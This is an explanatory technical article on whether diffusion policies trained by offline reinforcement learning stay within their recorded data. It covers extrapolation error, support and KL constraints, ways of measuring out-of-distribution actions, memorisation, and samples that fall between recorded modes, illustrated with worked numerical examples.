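# Whether diffusion policies trained by offline reinforcement learning stay within their data, and what this means for deployment

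## Learning to act from a fixed dataset with a diffusion model

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions from a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try anything out while it learns. The recordings might show people operating a robot arm, or doctors treating patients. Since 2022, many researchers have generated the decisions with a diffusion model, the kind of generative model best known for producing images. Generative models produce new examples that resemble their training data, so one might expect such a program to act much like the people or machines in its recordings. Whether it does so is important once the program controls something real.

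### The offline setting

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop. At time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$: for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints. A policy, meaning a rule that assigns actions (or probabilities of actions) to states, picks an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of all rewards from that point on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

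$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. In the ordinary, online form, the program acts, records what happened, adjusts its policy and acts again. In the offline form, it has only a fixed dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Whatever produced the recorded actions, whether people, a script or an earlier policy, is called the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where the dataset would consist of patients' treatment histories, with the physicians' choices as the actions. No hospital would let a partly trained policy experiment on patients to collect more data.

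Copying the behaviour policy is a fairly ordinary prediction problem. But offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the recorded behaviour, which requires acting differently in at least some states. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened under an action that nobody took. Standard machine learning predicts well on inputs that resemble its training data, but here the inputs move away from that data for two reasons. A new policy reaches new states, and searching for a high return favours actions with high predicted values, whether or not those predictions are right.

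### Extrapolation error

The predictions come from a critic, a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training usually pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ is the policy in training. The reward and the next state come from the dataset. The action $\pi(s')$ does not, and the dataset may hold nothing like it.

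Suppose the recordings of a car on a bend contain speeds between 30 and 50 km/h. The critic can fit values in that range well, but at 120 km/h its output depends on how the neural network extrapolates. If the output is too low, it does little harm because the policy avoids that speed anyway, but if it is too high, the policy selects that speed. The overestimate then enters the training target for the state before the bend and spreads from there to earlier states.

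Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem "extrapolation error" and traced it to several related causes. The dataset may lack data near the chosen action. When outcomes are partly random, a finite dataset misstates how often each one occurs. Training also weights each transition by its frequency in the data, so the critic may fit poorly on the states and actions the new policy visits.

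The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. In one experiment, the offline agent learned from everything another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, which should give broad coverage. In another, it learned from a million steps by a trained expert. The most telling experiment trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same growing record, but only one of them acted in the environment. The agent that did not act performed much worse in every trial. The offline agents also did worse than the data-collecting agents on the other two datasets, and the one trained on expert data soon moved to non-expert actions while its value estimates diverged.

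An agent learning online tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward, and lowers its estimate. An agent learning offline can't try the action, so it never sees the reward that would correct the estimate. The problem also affects agents that choose among discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested existing algorithms on recorded Atari games and found that they performed worse than the policy that had collected the data.

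Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. A generative model proposes actions similar to those recorded at the current state, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the critic picks the best. For deterministic environments with finitely many states, they proved that a policy constrained to the data in this way can eliminate extrapolation error, and that the corresponding form of Q-learning does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Real robots meet neither condition, but later methods kept BCQ's combination of a generative model to stay near the data and a critic to find actions with high reward.

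### How a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Diffuser, the planner described below, uses the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, developed for images. Write $x_0$ for a clean item from the dataset and $k = 1, \dots, K$ for the noise level, so that $t$ remains free for time in the environment. Each step of the forward process shrinks the item a little and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_k$. With $\bar\alpha_k = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_k)$, a single formula gives the result of the first $k$ steps:

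$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_k$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. The clean item's weight is then about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, when almost nothing but noise remains.

Training repeats one small exercise. Draw an item from the dataset, a noise level and some noise, combine them by the formula above, and train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the result. The loss is the squared error:

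$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

The diffusion training loss does not include reward. Every training input is a noised version of a real item in the dataset, so training gives little indication of how the network will respond to other kinds of input.

Since the noising formula has only two ingredients, a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean item:

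$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}.$$

For a perfectly trained network, $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all the clean items that could have produced $x_k$, each weighted by its probability. This average is close to one real item when noise is low, but at high noise it blends many items and may resemble none of them. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) applies the same formula to trajectories, using it to find recorded trajectories near a half-finished plan.

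So the sampler does not jump straight to the estimate. It starts from pure noise $x_K$ and takes $K$ small steps, each of which removes part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise $z$, except at the last step:

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{\beta_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)\right) + \sigma_k z.$$

The number $\sigma_k$ sets the size of the fresh noise. The same step can also be read in terms of the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. The score is approximately $-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$, so subtracting the predicted noise moves the sample toward regions where the noised data are denser. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two readings as mathematically equivalent, along with a third in which a velocity field carries noise to data.

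Flow matching starts from that third reading. It fixes a path from noise to data, trains a network to predict the velocity along the path, and generates samples by following that velocity without adding fresh noise. *Value Flows* (2025) credits flow matching with simpler training and faster generation. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) states that when the path passes through the same noised distributions as a diffusion process, its velocity equals that of diffusion's own noise-free sampler.

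### Policies and planners

In a diffusion policy, the item $x_0$ is an action, or a short run of actions, and the network receives the current state as an extra input. Diffusion policies first attracted interest because recorded behaviour is often varied. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that fits a single Gaussian bell curve to their steering centres it on the obstacle, whereas a diffusion model can represent both groups. According to *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026), the first offline studies used diffusion to fit complicated behaviour policies, and later work tried to outperform those policies.

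In a diffusion planner, $x_0$ is a whole future trajectory. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, Diffuser. Earlier planners learned a model of the environment and then searched for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome. The search tended to favour plans that scored well because of the model's errors, so the plans often looked more like adversarial examples (inputs tuned to fool a network) than like good behaviour. This problem is much like extrapolation error, except that the errors are in the learned environment model instead of the critic. Diffuser combines the model and the search, so planning consists almost entirely of sampling a trajectory.

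Diffuser represents a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. To choose an action, it fills the array with noise and denoises all columns together. After each denoising step, it overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state. If the task has a reward, Diffuser also uses a separate network to predict return and shifts the sample towards higher predicted return during denoising. The robot executes the first action of the finished plan, then the procedure repeats from the new state. For a maze with a known goal, Janner and colleagues fixed both the start and the goal, let the model fill in the route between them, and followed the whole plan without replanning.

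Each denoising step uses only neighbouring columns, so the model makes nearby parts of a route consistent and, over many steps, the whole route coherent. This lets it join pieces of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Trained only on straight paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed. Such a path is new as a whole, but its parts, apart from the turn, are in the data, so it would be odd to count it as a failure. Whether an output is out-of-distribution, meaning roughly that the data cover it little or not at all, therefore depends on whether one is judging a state, an action or a trajectory.

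Some later planners generate only states and use a second network to infer the action that leads from one state to the next. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models and found this arrangement clearly better for robots with many joints and about equal in simple mazes.

Imitation alone does not raise the return. Lu and colleagues compare three ways to seek reward while sampling:

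- Reward-gradient guidance adds the critic's gradient to each denoising step, as Diffuser does.
- Return conditioning gives the model a high desired return as an extra input.
- Selection draws many unsteered samples and keeps the one with the highest value under the critic.

A policy can also be trained with a critic. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* lists methods that give high-value actions more weight in the diffusion loss, and others that add the critic's rating of generated actions to that loss.

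### D4RL and its scores

Most measurements in this field come from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulated tasks for offline reinforcement learning. A typical dataset holds about a million time steps. The algorithm learns only from the dataset, and researchers then test the finished policy in a simulator. Tasks differ a lot in where the recorded actions came from and in what a full score means.

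| Tasks | Source of the recorded actions | What a score of 100 means |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D: move a ball to a goal | A route planner with a hand-designed controller, heading for random goals | The return of that controller |
| AntMaze: walk a four-legged robot to a goal | A trained walking policy that follows planned waypoints | An estimate of the highest possible score |
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d: run or hop forward | Policies at various stages of online training | The return of an agent trained online |
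| Franka Kitchen: use a robot arm on a kettle, a microwave and cupboards | Human demonstrations | An estimate of the highest possible score |

The normalised score places a policy's average return between that of random actions, at 0, and that of the reference in the last column, at 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{reference return} - \text{random return}}.$$

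*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a random return of −280.18 and a reference return of 12,135 for HalfCheetah, so a score of 50 means a return of about 5,927. Scores can exceed 100. Diffuser averaged 119.5 in Maze2D, against 47.0 for IQL, a strong method without diffusion. On the running and hopping robots, it averaged 77.5, about the same as the 77.6 of CQL, another strong method without diffusion. Diffuser did badly in AntMaze, where Lu and colleagues list 13.3 for it and 57.1 for IQL. Their own planner, which relies on selection, reached 83.2.

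These scores measure only return, so a policy can score high with actions that are not in the dataset if the simulator rewards them, and can score low by faithfully copying poor data. Fu and colleagues also warn that researchers often tune their settings by testing in the simulator, which someone with only a dataset cannot do. This makes the results look better than those of a truly offline system.

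### Why diffusion looked like an answer

BCQ had already used a generative model to keep actions near those in the dataset, and diffusion models fit complicated data unusually well. They are trained only to reproduce that data faithfully. A perfect diffusion model, sampled exactly and without steering, would produce actions in the same proportions as the behaviour policy. The hope was that the critic would then judge only the sort of action it had learned from, which would limit the harm from extrapolation error. Actual systems, however, learn from finite data, steer their samples towards reward, and run in states that may be missing from the dataset, so their actions may not stay within what the data cover.

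## What it means for a policy to stay within its data

The phrase "within the data" has at least five meanings, and a policy can stay within its data in one sense while leaving it in another. Researchers use the word "support" for several of them, which makes their claims hard to compare.

### Five definitions

Mathematically, the support of a probability distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. A point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has a nonzero probability, however low. For a policy, the distribution is $\beta(a \mid s)$, the probability or density with which the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a driver's steering angle followed a bell curve centred on 0° with a standard deviation of 5°, then 170° would be in the support, although no driver would produce it in the lifetime of the universe.

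*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) instead counts an action as supported in state $s$ only if $\beta(a \mid s)$ is at least some small threshold $\varepsilon$. Any practical threshold rules out 170°, but someone has to choose it. For continuous actions, the choice depends on the units, since the same distribution has a density 57 times higher per radian than per degree.

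Data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface within a larger space, called a manifold, have no probability density over that space. Trajectories are an example. The Hopper robot has 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action, so a plan of 32 steps contains 448 numbers. If the dynamics are deterministic, the first state and the 32 actions determine the rest, so only 107 numbers can vary freely. Plans that obey the dynamics therefore lie on a surface of at most 107 dimensions, and almost any small random change to a plan moves it off that surface. Even a plan on the surface can be far from every recorded one.

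The set of actions seen in a given state depends on the recordings, not on the policy that produced them. Of the five, it is the closest to what the critic has learned from. In a board game, one could list the moves recorded in each position. A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the list usually has one entry, and any usable version has to pool actions from similar states. Sun and Cheng (2026) point out in *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies* that many states in offline datasets appear once or with only a handful of actions.

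A trajectory is feasible if the real environment could produce it, whether or not it appears in the data. Each state must follow from the previous state and action, and the path must not go through walls. A single action is feasible if the motors can carry it out. Accurate recordings of a real system are always feasible, but most feasible trajectories are not in any dataset.

### Four hard cases

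The definitions conflict in some ordinary situations. The first case in the table is the earlier example of the obstacle that drivers pass on either side, with a policy that drives straight at it.

| | Driving straight at the obstacle | A new route joined from recorded pieces | An action common in the data but never taken in this state | A dangerous action in the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
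| Literal support | Inside if a demonstrator could ever do it, even by a slip | Depends on who drove the pieces | Inside if the demonstrators could have done it here | Inside |
| Minimum density | Outside | Inside at each step, perhaps not as a whole | Probably outside | Inside unless it is rare |
| Manifold | Inside, for a single steering angle | Inside if the join obeys the dynamics | Inside, for the action alone | Inside |
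| Actions seen in this state | Outside | Inside, except perhaps at the join | Outside | Inside |
| Feasibility | The action is feasible, the path through the obstacle is not | Usually feasible | Feasible | Feasible |

For the obstacle example, minimum density and the actions seen in this state are the useful criteria. The manifold criterion doesn't help because a steering angle is a single number, so the manifold is the whole line of possible angles, including straight ahead. A feasibility check is more likely to detect the mistake with a planner, because a planner produces the whole path, which can be checked against the obstacle.

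A route that joins parts of two recorded routes is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how the behaviour policy and the state are defined. Suppose Anna always drives from A through a crossroads to B, and Ben always drives from C through the same crossroads to D. Neither ever drives from A to D, so that trajectory has probability zero. But offline reinforcement learning usually pools the drivers into one behaviour policy that depends only on the current state. If the state is just the car's position, half the recorded actions at the crossroads lead towards D, so a car starting from A has an even chance of ending there. If the state also includes velocity, the route is outside the data again, because no car arriving from A ever turned towards D.

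It seems more sensible to judge a joined route step by step, and to check separately that the join is feasible, than to apply a density threshold to the whole trajectory. A route with 20 junctions and an even two-way choice at each has a probability of about one in a million whether or not it was recorded, so the threshold would not separate recorded routes from new ones.

An action can be common in the data but new in a particular state. For example, driving recordings may contain thousands of instances of full throttle on motorways and none on a wet bend. A check that compares the action with all recorded actions will accept full throttle on the bend, even though the critic was never trained on that combination. We can't tell from the recordings whether the combination is in the literal support, because the drivers might do it once in ten million bends or might be people who would never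 do it.

A policy can stay within its data and still be unsafe to deploy, because none of the five definitions refers to harm. Suppose the data include a driver who overtook before a blind bend and happened to meet nobody. Only a density threshold could exclude this action, and it would exclude a rare but necessary emergency stop just as readily.

### Limiting the support or the whole distribution

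A designer who wants to keep a policy near its data can restrict which actions it takes, or restrict how often it takes each one. Under a support constraint, the learned policy $\pi$ must give zero probability to any action with $\beta(a \mid s) < \varepsilon$, and may divide its probability among the other actions however it likes. Under a distribution constraint, $\pi$ as a whole must stay close to $\beta$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

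$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical.

Suppose the behaviour policy picks among ten actions at random, each with probability 0.1. A support constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows the learned policy to take the best action every time, but a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence allows it to do so only about 26% of the time. Kumar and colleagues object to distribution constraints in general because, if the recorded behaviour is close to random, the learned policy must be close to random too, even when the data are good enough to learn a strong policy. They count BCQ, the earlier method that proposes actions with a generative model, as implicitly imposing such a constraint.

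A KL limit can also be too loose. If the behaviour policy chooses an action once in a million times, a learned policy could choose it 1% of the time, ten thousand times as often, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08.

This bears directly on diffusion policies. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) trains one under a KL constraint, for which the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big),$$

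where a larger $\eta$ keeps the policy closer to the data. The exponential is never zero, so $\pi^*$ has the same literal support as $\beta$. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* presents the constraint as a guarantee against out-of-distribution actions. That is too strong if "out-of-distribution" includes actions the data barely cover. An action one millionth as likely as another under $\beta$ becomes equally likely under $\pi^*$ once the critic rates it higher by about $13.8\,\eta$.

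Kumar and colleagues' case for support constraints rests on a bound. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a constraint permits. Up to a small constant factor, the average gap between the learned values and the best achievable ones is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi).$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the critic's error in a single update, averaged over recorded states, for the permitted policy that makes this average largest. $C(\Pi)$ reflects how much more often the permitted policies could visit some state than it appears in the data. It equals 1 if only the behaviour policy is permitted, and it can be infinite if permitted policies reach states with no data. $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures the loss that results if the best policy is not permitted. Loosening the constraint raises $C(\Pi)$ and lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$, and the threshold $\varepsilon$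 controls both.

A small grid example illustrates the trade-off. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right with occasional random moves. Without a constraint, large errors spread from poorly covered actions into the well-covered part of the grid. If the learner evaluates only the behaviour policy, the errors stay small, but it learns the values of heading for the wrong corner. A support constraint confines most of the error to the poorly covered region and still allows a good route.

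The argument depends on the assumption that a large neural network can fit rare actions as well as common ones, so the critic is about equally accurate everywhere within the support. A supported action should then be safe to evaluate even if it makes up a tiny part of the data. This assumption is plausible for moderately rare actions, but less so for actions near the threshold.

In practice $\beta$ is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), approximates the support constraint with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD compares two sets of samples by how similar their members are within each set and across the two. With unlimited samples, it is zero only when the distributions match exactly, so it is suited to a distribution constraint. With four or five samples, though, the estimate is hardly sensitive to a distribution's shape.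 In simulations with ten samples or fewer, the estimated MMD between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution over roughly the same range was slightly lower than between the Gaussian and itself. Minimising the MMD with so few samples therefore tends to match the range and leave the shape fairly free.

The experiments mostly favoured BEAR. On a million steps of data from partly trained policies, it clearly beat BCQ, whose results often resembled those of plain imitation. On data from random policies, BCQ did poorly, while an ordinary unconstrained algorithm often did well, as expected if a random policy has already covered every action. Replacing the MMD constraint with a KL constraint gave worse results on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning, but worked well on HalfCheetah.

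The strength of this evidence for support constraints depends on how well MMD measures support when estimated from a few samples. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the justification for this use of MMD as largely empirical and reports unstable value estimates on some datasets with narrow coverage. Kumar and colleagues leave a sound method for high-dimensional actions to future research. They also warn that limiting actions state by state can be too cautious when several policies produced the data.

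### Why the literal question has a trivial answer

Taken literally, the question of whether a diffusion policy ever leaves its data has two opposite answers, and neither is informative.

A dataset of a million transitions is a finite set of points, which takes up no volume in a continuous space. A policy that samples from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of matching one of them exactly. If staying within the data required an exact match, practically every generated action would be outside it, including one that differed from a recorded action by a billionth of a degree.

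A diffusion policy gives every region of the action space some probability, however small, as long as the network's predictions stay within some limit. This is because the Gaussian noise used in sampling can take any value. The last step adds no noise, but it also changes the action little. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, it subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise. Programs usually clip the finished action to the motors' limits, as Sun and Cheng do, but every action within those limits remains possible. Such a policy therefore can't satisfy a support constraint exactly, even if it never takes a bad action in practice.

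This problem remains if we ask what the behaviour policy could have done. Suppose a robot chooses left or right at random at each of 40 forks in a maze, and only one sequence of turns leads to the exit. Its chance of getting out is about one in a trillion, so in a million recorded runs it will almost certainly never have come close. It is unclear whether a successful run would be out-of-distribution, because the behaviour policy could produce one but the data almost certainly doesn't contain one.

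It makes sense to say that the successful run is inside the behaviour policy's support and also out-of-distribution. The robot could have produced it, so it belongs to the distribution that the dataset samples. But successful runs are such a small part of that distribution that they have almost no effect on training. A model could be completely wrong about the far end of the maze and still fit the recordings as well as any model can. For judging whether a model's predictions are reliable, whether the recordings cover a run matters more than whether the robot could have produced it. With many trillions of recordings, the successful run would no longer be out-of-distribution, even if the robot behaved the same way.

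### How often and how far

Since some straying is always possible, it is more useful to ask how often a policy strays and by how much. Sun and Cheng define the OOD rate of a policy in a state as the probability that it generates an action outside the dataset's support there, written $\mathcal{S}(s)$, and then average over states:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\Pr_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[a \notin \mathcal{S}(s)\big]\Big].$$

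Nobody can observe $\mathcal{S}(s)$ directly, so it must be estimated from nearest neighbours. The procedure rescales states and actions by the dataset's means and standard deviations, finds the 50 recorded states most similar to the current one, and flags a generated action if its distance exceeds the 95th percentile for those neighbours. The procedure doesn't specify which distance to use, but a natural choice is the distance from an action to the nearest recorded one.

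Suppose the 50 neighbours all show a car approaching the obstacle, and negative steering angles mean left. On each side, 23 drivers steered at angles spaced half a degree apart, from 14.5° to 25.5°. Two went further left, at −27° and −29.5°, and two went further right, at 27.5° and 31.5°. The distance from each recorded angle to the nearest other one is 0.5° for 46 of the drivers, and 1.5°, 2°, 2.5° and 4° for the remaining four. The 95th percentile of these distances is the 48th smallest, which is 2°. A generated angle of 20.2° passes the test because it is 0.2° from the nearest recorded angle. The test flags driving straight, which is 14.5° from the nearest recorded angle.

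The test also flags two of the genuine drivers, those at −29.5° and 31.5°, because a threshold at the 95th percentile always leaves roughly the most unusual 5% of the data beyond it. An OOD rate of 5% is therefore no evidence that a policy strays from its data. The natural comparison is with the rate for genuine actions that were kept out of the calculation. A policy that sticks to typical actions can have a rate below 5%, as some of Sun and Cheng's do.

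Whether an action counts as within the data depends on the choice of distance. If the example had used the distance from the average of the 50 angles, which is 0.05°, driving straight at the obstacle would have looked like the most normal action.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The test always finds 50 nearest states, even when none of them is close, so it returns an answer in situations the data don't cover. Distance may also be a poor measure of similarity in high-dimensional spaces, a problem that Kumar and colleagues raise about the similarity measure in their own method. Finally, the estimate needs many samples. Under a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 independent actions are enough to get within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence.

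The OOD rate also counts small and large departures from the support equally. *LRT-Diffusion* (2025), the extended version of Sun and Cheng's paper, offers two ways to bound the critic's average error. One uses the rate, with a single worst-case error for everything outside the support. The other uses the average distance from the support, and assumes that the error grows at most in proportion to that distance. The rate and the average distance can rank policies differently. A policy that strays by 10 units in 1% of its actions has a lower OOD rate than one that strays by 0.1 units in 20% of its actions, but its average distance is five times as large. It seems best to report both measures where possible.

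Even a low rate of out-of-distribution actions can add up over an episode. At 1% per action, a walking robot that acts 1,000 times will take about ten of them on average. This assumes that the rate stays constant, but Sun and Cheng measure their rate on states drawn from the dataset, whereas a deployed policy acts in states that its own earlier actions led to.

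## Diffusion models without reward guidance

The simplest diffusion policy imitates the recorded actions and ignores reward. Since nothing pushes it towards high predicted values, any strange action it takes in a familiar state must come from the diffusion model itself. Such actions do occur, and how often depends on the amount of data, the network and the number of denoising steps.

### Keeping recorded behaviours apart

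The argument for diffusion policies is that they can avoid the failure in the earlier obstacle example, where a policy that outputs a single Gaussian averages left and right and steers straight ahead. In *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) demonstrated this failure in two dimensions. Their method, Diffusion-QL, trains a diffusion policy both to imitate the data and to raise a critic's rating, but they first tested imitation alone.

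The dataset held 10,000 actions and no states. Each action was a point in a square running from −1 to 1 in both directions. A quarter of the actions came from each of four Gaussian clusters, centred 0.8 above, below, left and right of the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-fitting single Gaussian peaks in the middle, where there are no actions, and has a standard deviation of about 0.57 in each direction. Only about 5% of its samples fall within 0.15 of a cluster's centre, compared with 99% of the actions in the dataset.

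Two more flexible methods also fit the data poorly. A variational autoencoder, the kind of generative model that BCQ uses, covered the four clusters but put a lot of probability between them. A policy trained with BEAR's similarity measure, the MMD, placed its actions near the edges of the square. A diffusion model with 50 denoising steps reproduced all four clusters.

This was an advantage over earlier policies, but the test was easy. It supplied 10,000 actions for a single situation, whereas a robot dataset often has one action per state. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods by plotting samples, which would not reveal an error that occurs once in 100,000 actions. The policy also fit the data less closely with fewer diffusion steps. When they added the critic and used only two steps, a few actions landed near regions without data. They used five steps for the D4RL tasks to save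 computing time, so the policies with the published scores probably fit their data less closely than the one in the plot.

### A perfect fit only repeats the data

A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly would never produce anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out the argument, which earlier theoretical work had established. A dataset contains finitely many items $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$. Adding noise turns it into a mixture of Gaussian bumps, one around a slightly shrunken copy of each item. The best possible estimate of the clean item is then a weighted average of the training items:

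$$\hat{x}_0(x_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_k - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_k)}\right).$$

Each denoising step moves the sample towards this average. If the sample is a little closer to one item than to the others, that item's weight grows, which pulls the sample closer still. As the noise shrinks, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the sampler ends on a single training item.

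"Perfect" here means perfectly fitted to the recordings. A model that matched the behaviour policy itself would also produce actions that the policy could have taken but didn't. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of fit, because it is computed only from the recordings. Any new action a diffusion model produces therefore comes from fitting the recordings imperfectly, whether the action is a sensible variation or a mistake.

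Some robot policies come close to fitting their training data perfectly. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical policy has over 100 million parameters but is trained on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. The paper first illustrates the effect with points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points when trained on 20, and filled in the whole outline when trained on 100,000. A network with about 146 parameters produced something like a hexagon even when trained on 100,000 points.

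They then trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. When the cup was between training positions, the arm closely repeated one of the four nearest demonstrations rather than blending them. To measure copying, He and colleagues divided the distance from the generated motion to its nearest recording by the distance between the two nearest recordings, and subtracted the result from 1. An exact replay scores 1 and a motion halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. With the cup in its training positions, the scores were close to 1, and they stayed there when distracting objects were added. A lookup table, which finds the most similar recorded situation and replays its actions, performed about as well as the diffusion policy on small datasets and took 0.34% of the time.

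This policy stays within the recorded action sequences almost perfectly, yet it may reach for a place where the cup isn't. He and colleagues state that their score measures recall, not whether the action works. The result also comes from one task with very little data. A policy trained on a D4RL dataset with a million steps could behave quite differently, and He and colleagues expect policies to generalise more as datasets grow.

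### Samples between two recorded behaviours

A dataset with just two items shows how imperfect fitting can put samples where no data lie. Let the items be −1 and +1, equally common, and think of them as steering left and steering right around the obstacle. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, leaving out the shrinking for simplicity. Given a noisy value $x$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it started at +1:

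$$P(+1 \mid x) = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2s^2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x/s^2}}.$$

The best estimate of the clean value is $P(+1 \mid x) - P(-1 \mid x)$, which simplifies to

$$\hat{x}_0(x) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right).$$

At high noise this is a gentle slope, and as the noise shrinks it becomes a jump.

| Noise $s$ | Clean estimate when $x = 0.1$ | Width of the band where the estimate lies between −0.9 and 0.9 |
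|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, and training does little to make them fit the jump accurately. At $s = 0.2$, only about one noisy training input in 830,000 falls inside the band, so an error there barely changes the loss.

Suppose the network smooths the curve at $s = 0.2$ to $\tanh(4x)$, the correct curve for $s = 0.5$. If the sampler has been accurate so far and now outputs its clean estimate, about one sample in 1,300 falls between −0.9 and 0.9, compared with one in 830,000 for the exact curve. Some of these samples are close to 0, which means driving straight at the obstacle. Further denoising steps would move many of them away from 0, so samplers with few steps are more likely to produce such samples.

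Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, observed this in trained networks. A mode is a region where data are concentrated, such as one of the two steering directions, and mode interpolation means generating samples between modes. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and drew 100 million samples. Some samples fell between the Gaussians, where the training set had no points and the true density was practically zero. Moving the third centre from 3 to 4 made samples between the second and third Gaussians much rarer. More training data and more denoising steps also reduced stray samples.

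In the most convincing experiment, the sampler stayed the same but the true score, which is known exactly for a mixture of Gaussians, replaced the network, and the stray samples disappeared. The learned score was also visibly smoother than the true one during the last 20 of the 1,000 denoising steps. Together these results are strong evidence that smoothing by the network causes the stray samples, at least in one dimension.

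With 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples lay between nearest neighbours, and they still did when Aithal and colleagues rotated the grid into a diamond. For a policy, this suggests that the risk lies in narrow gaps between actions. For example, the steering angles that take a car past a parked bicycle on the left and on the right differ only slightly, but a car steered at an angle between them would hit the bicycle.

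The robot in the study by He and colleagues showed no such blending, but the two findings are compatible. The robot's network had nearly memorised its data, and a handful of trials would be unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand actions. Neither study measured how often a diffusion policy trained on a standard offline dataset produces an action that falls in a gap in the data.

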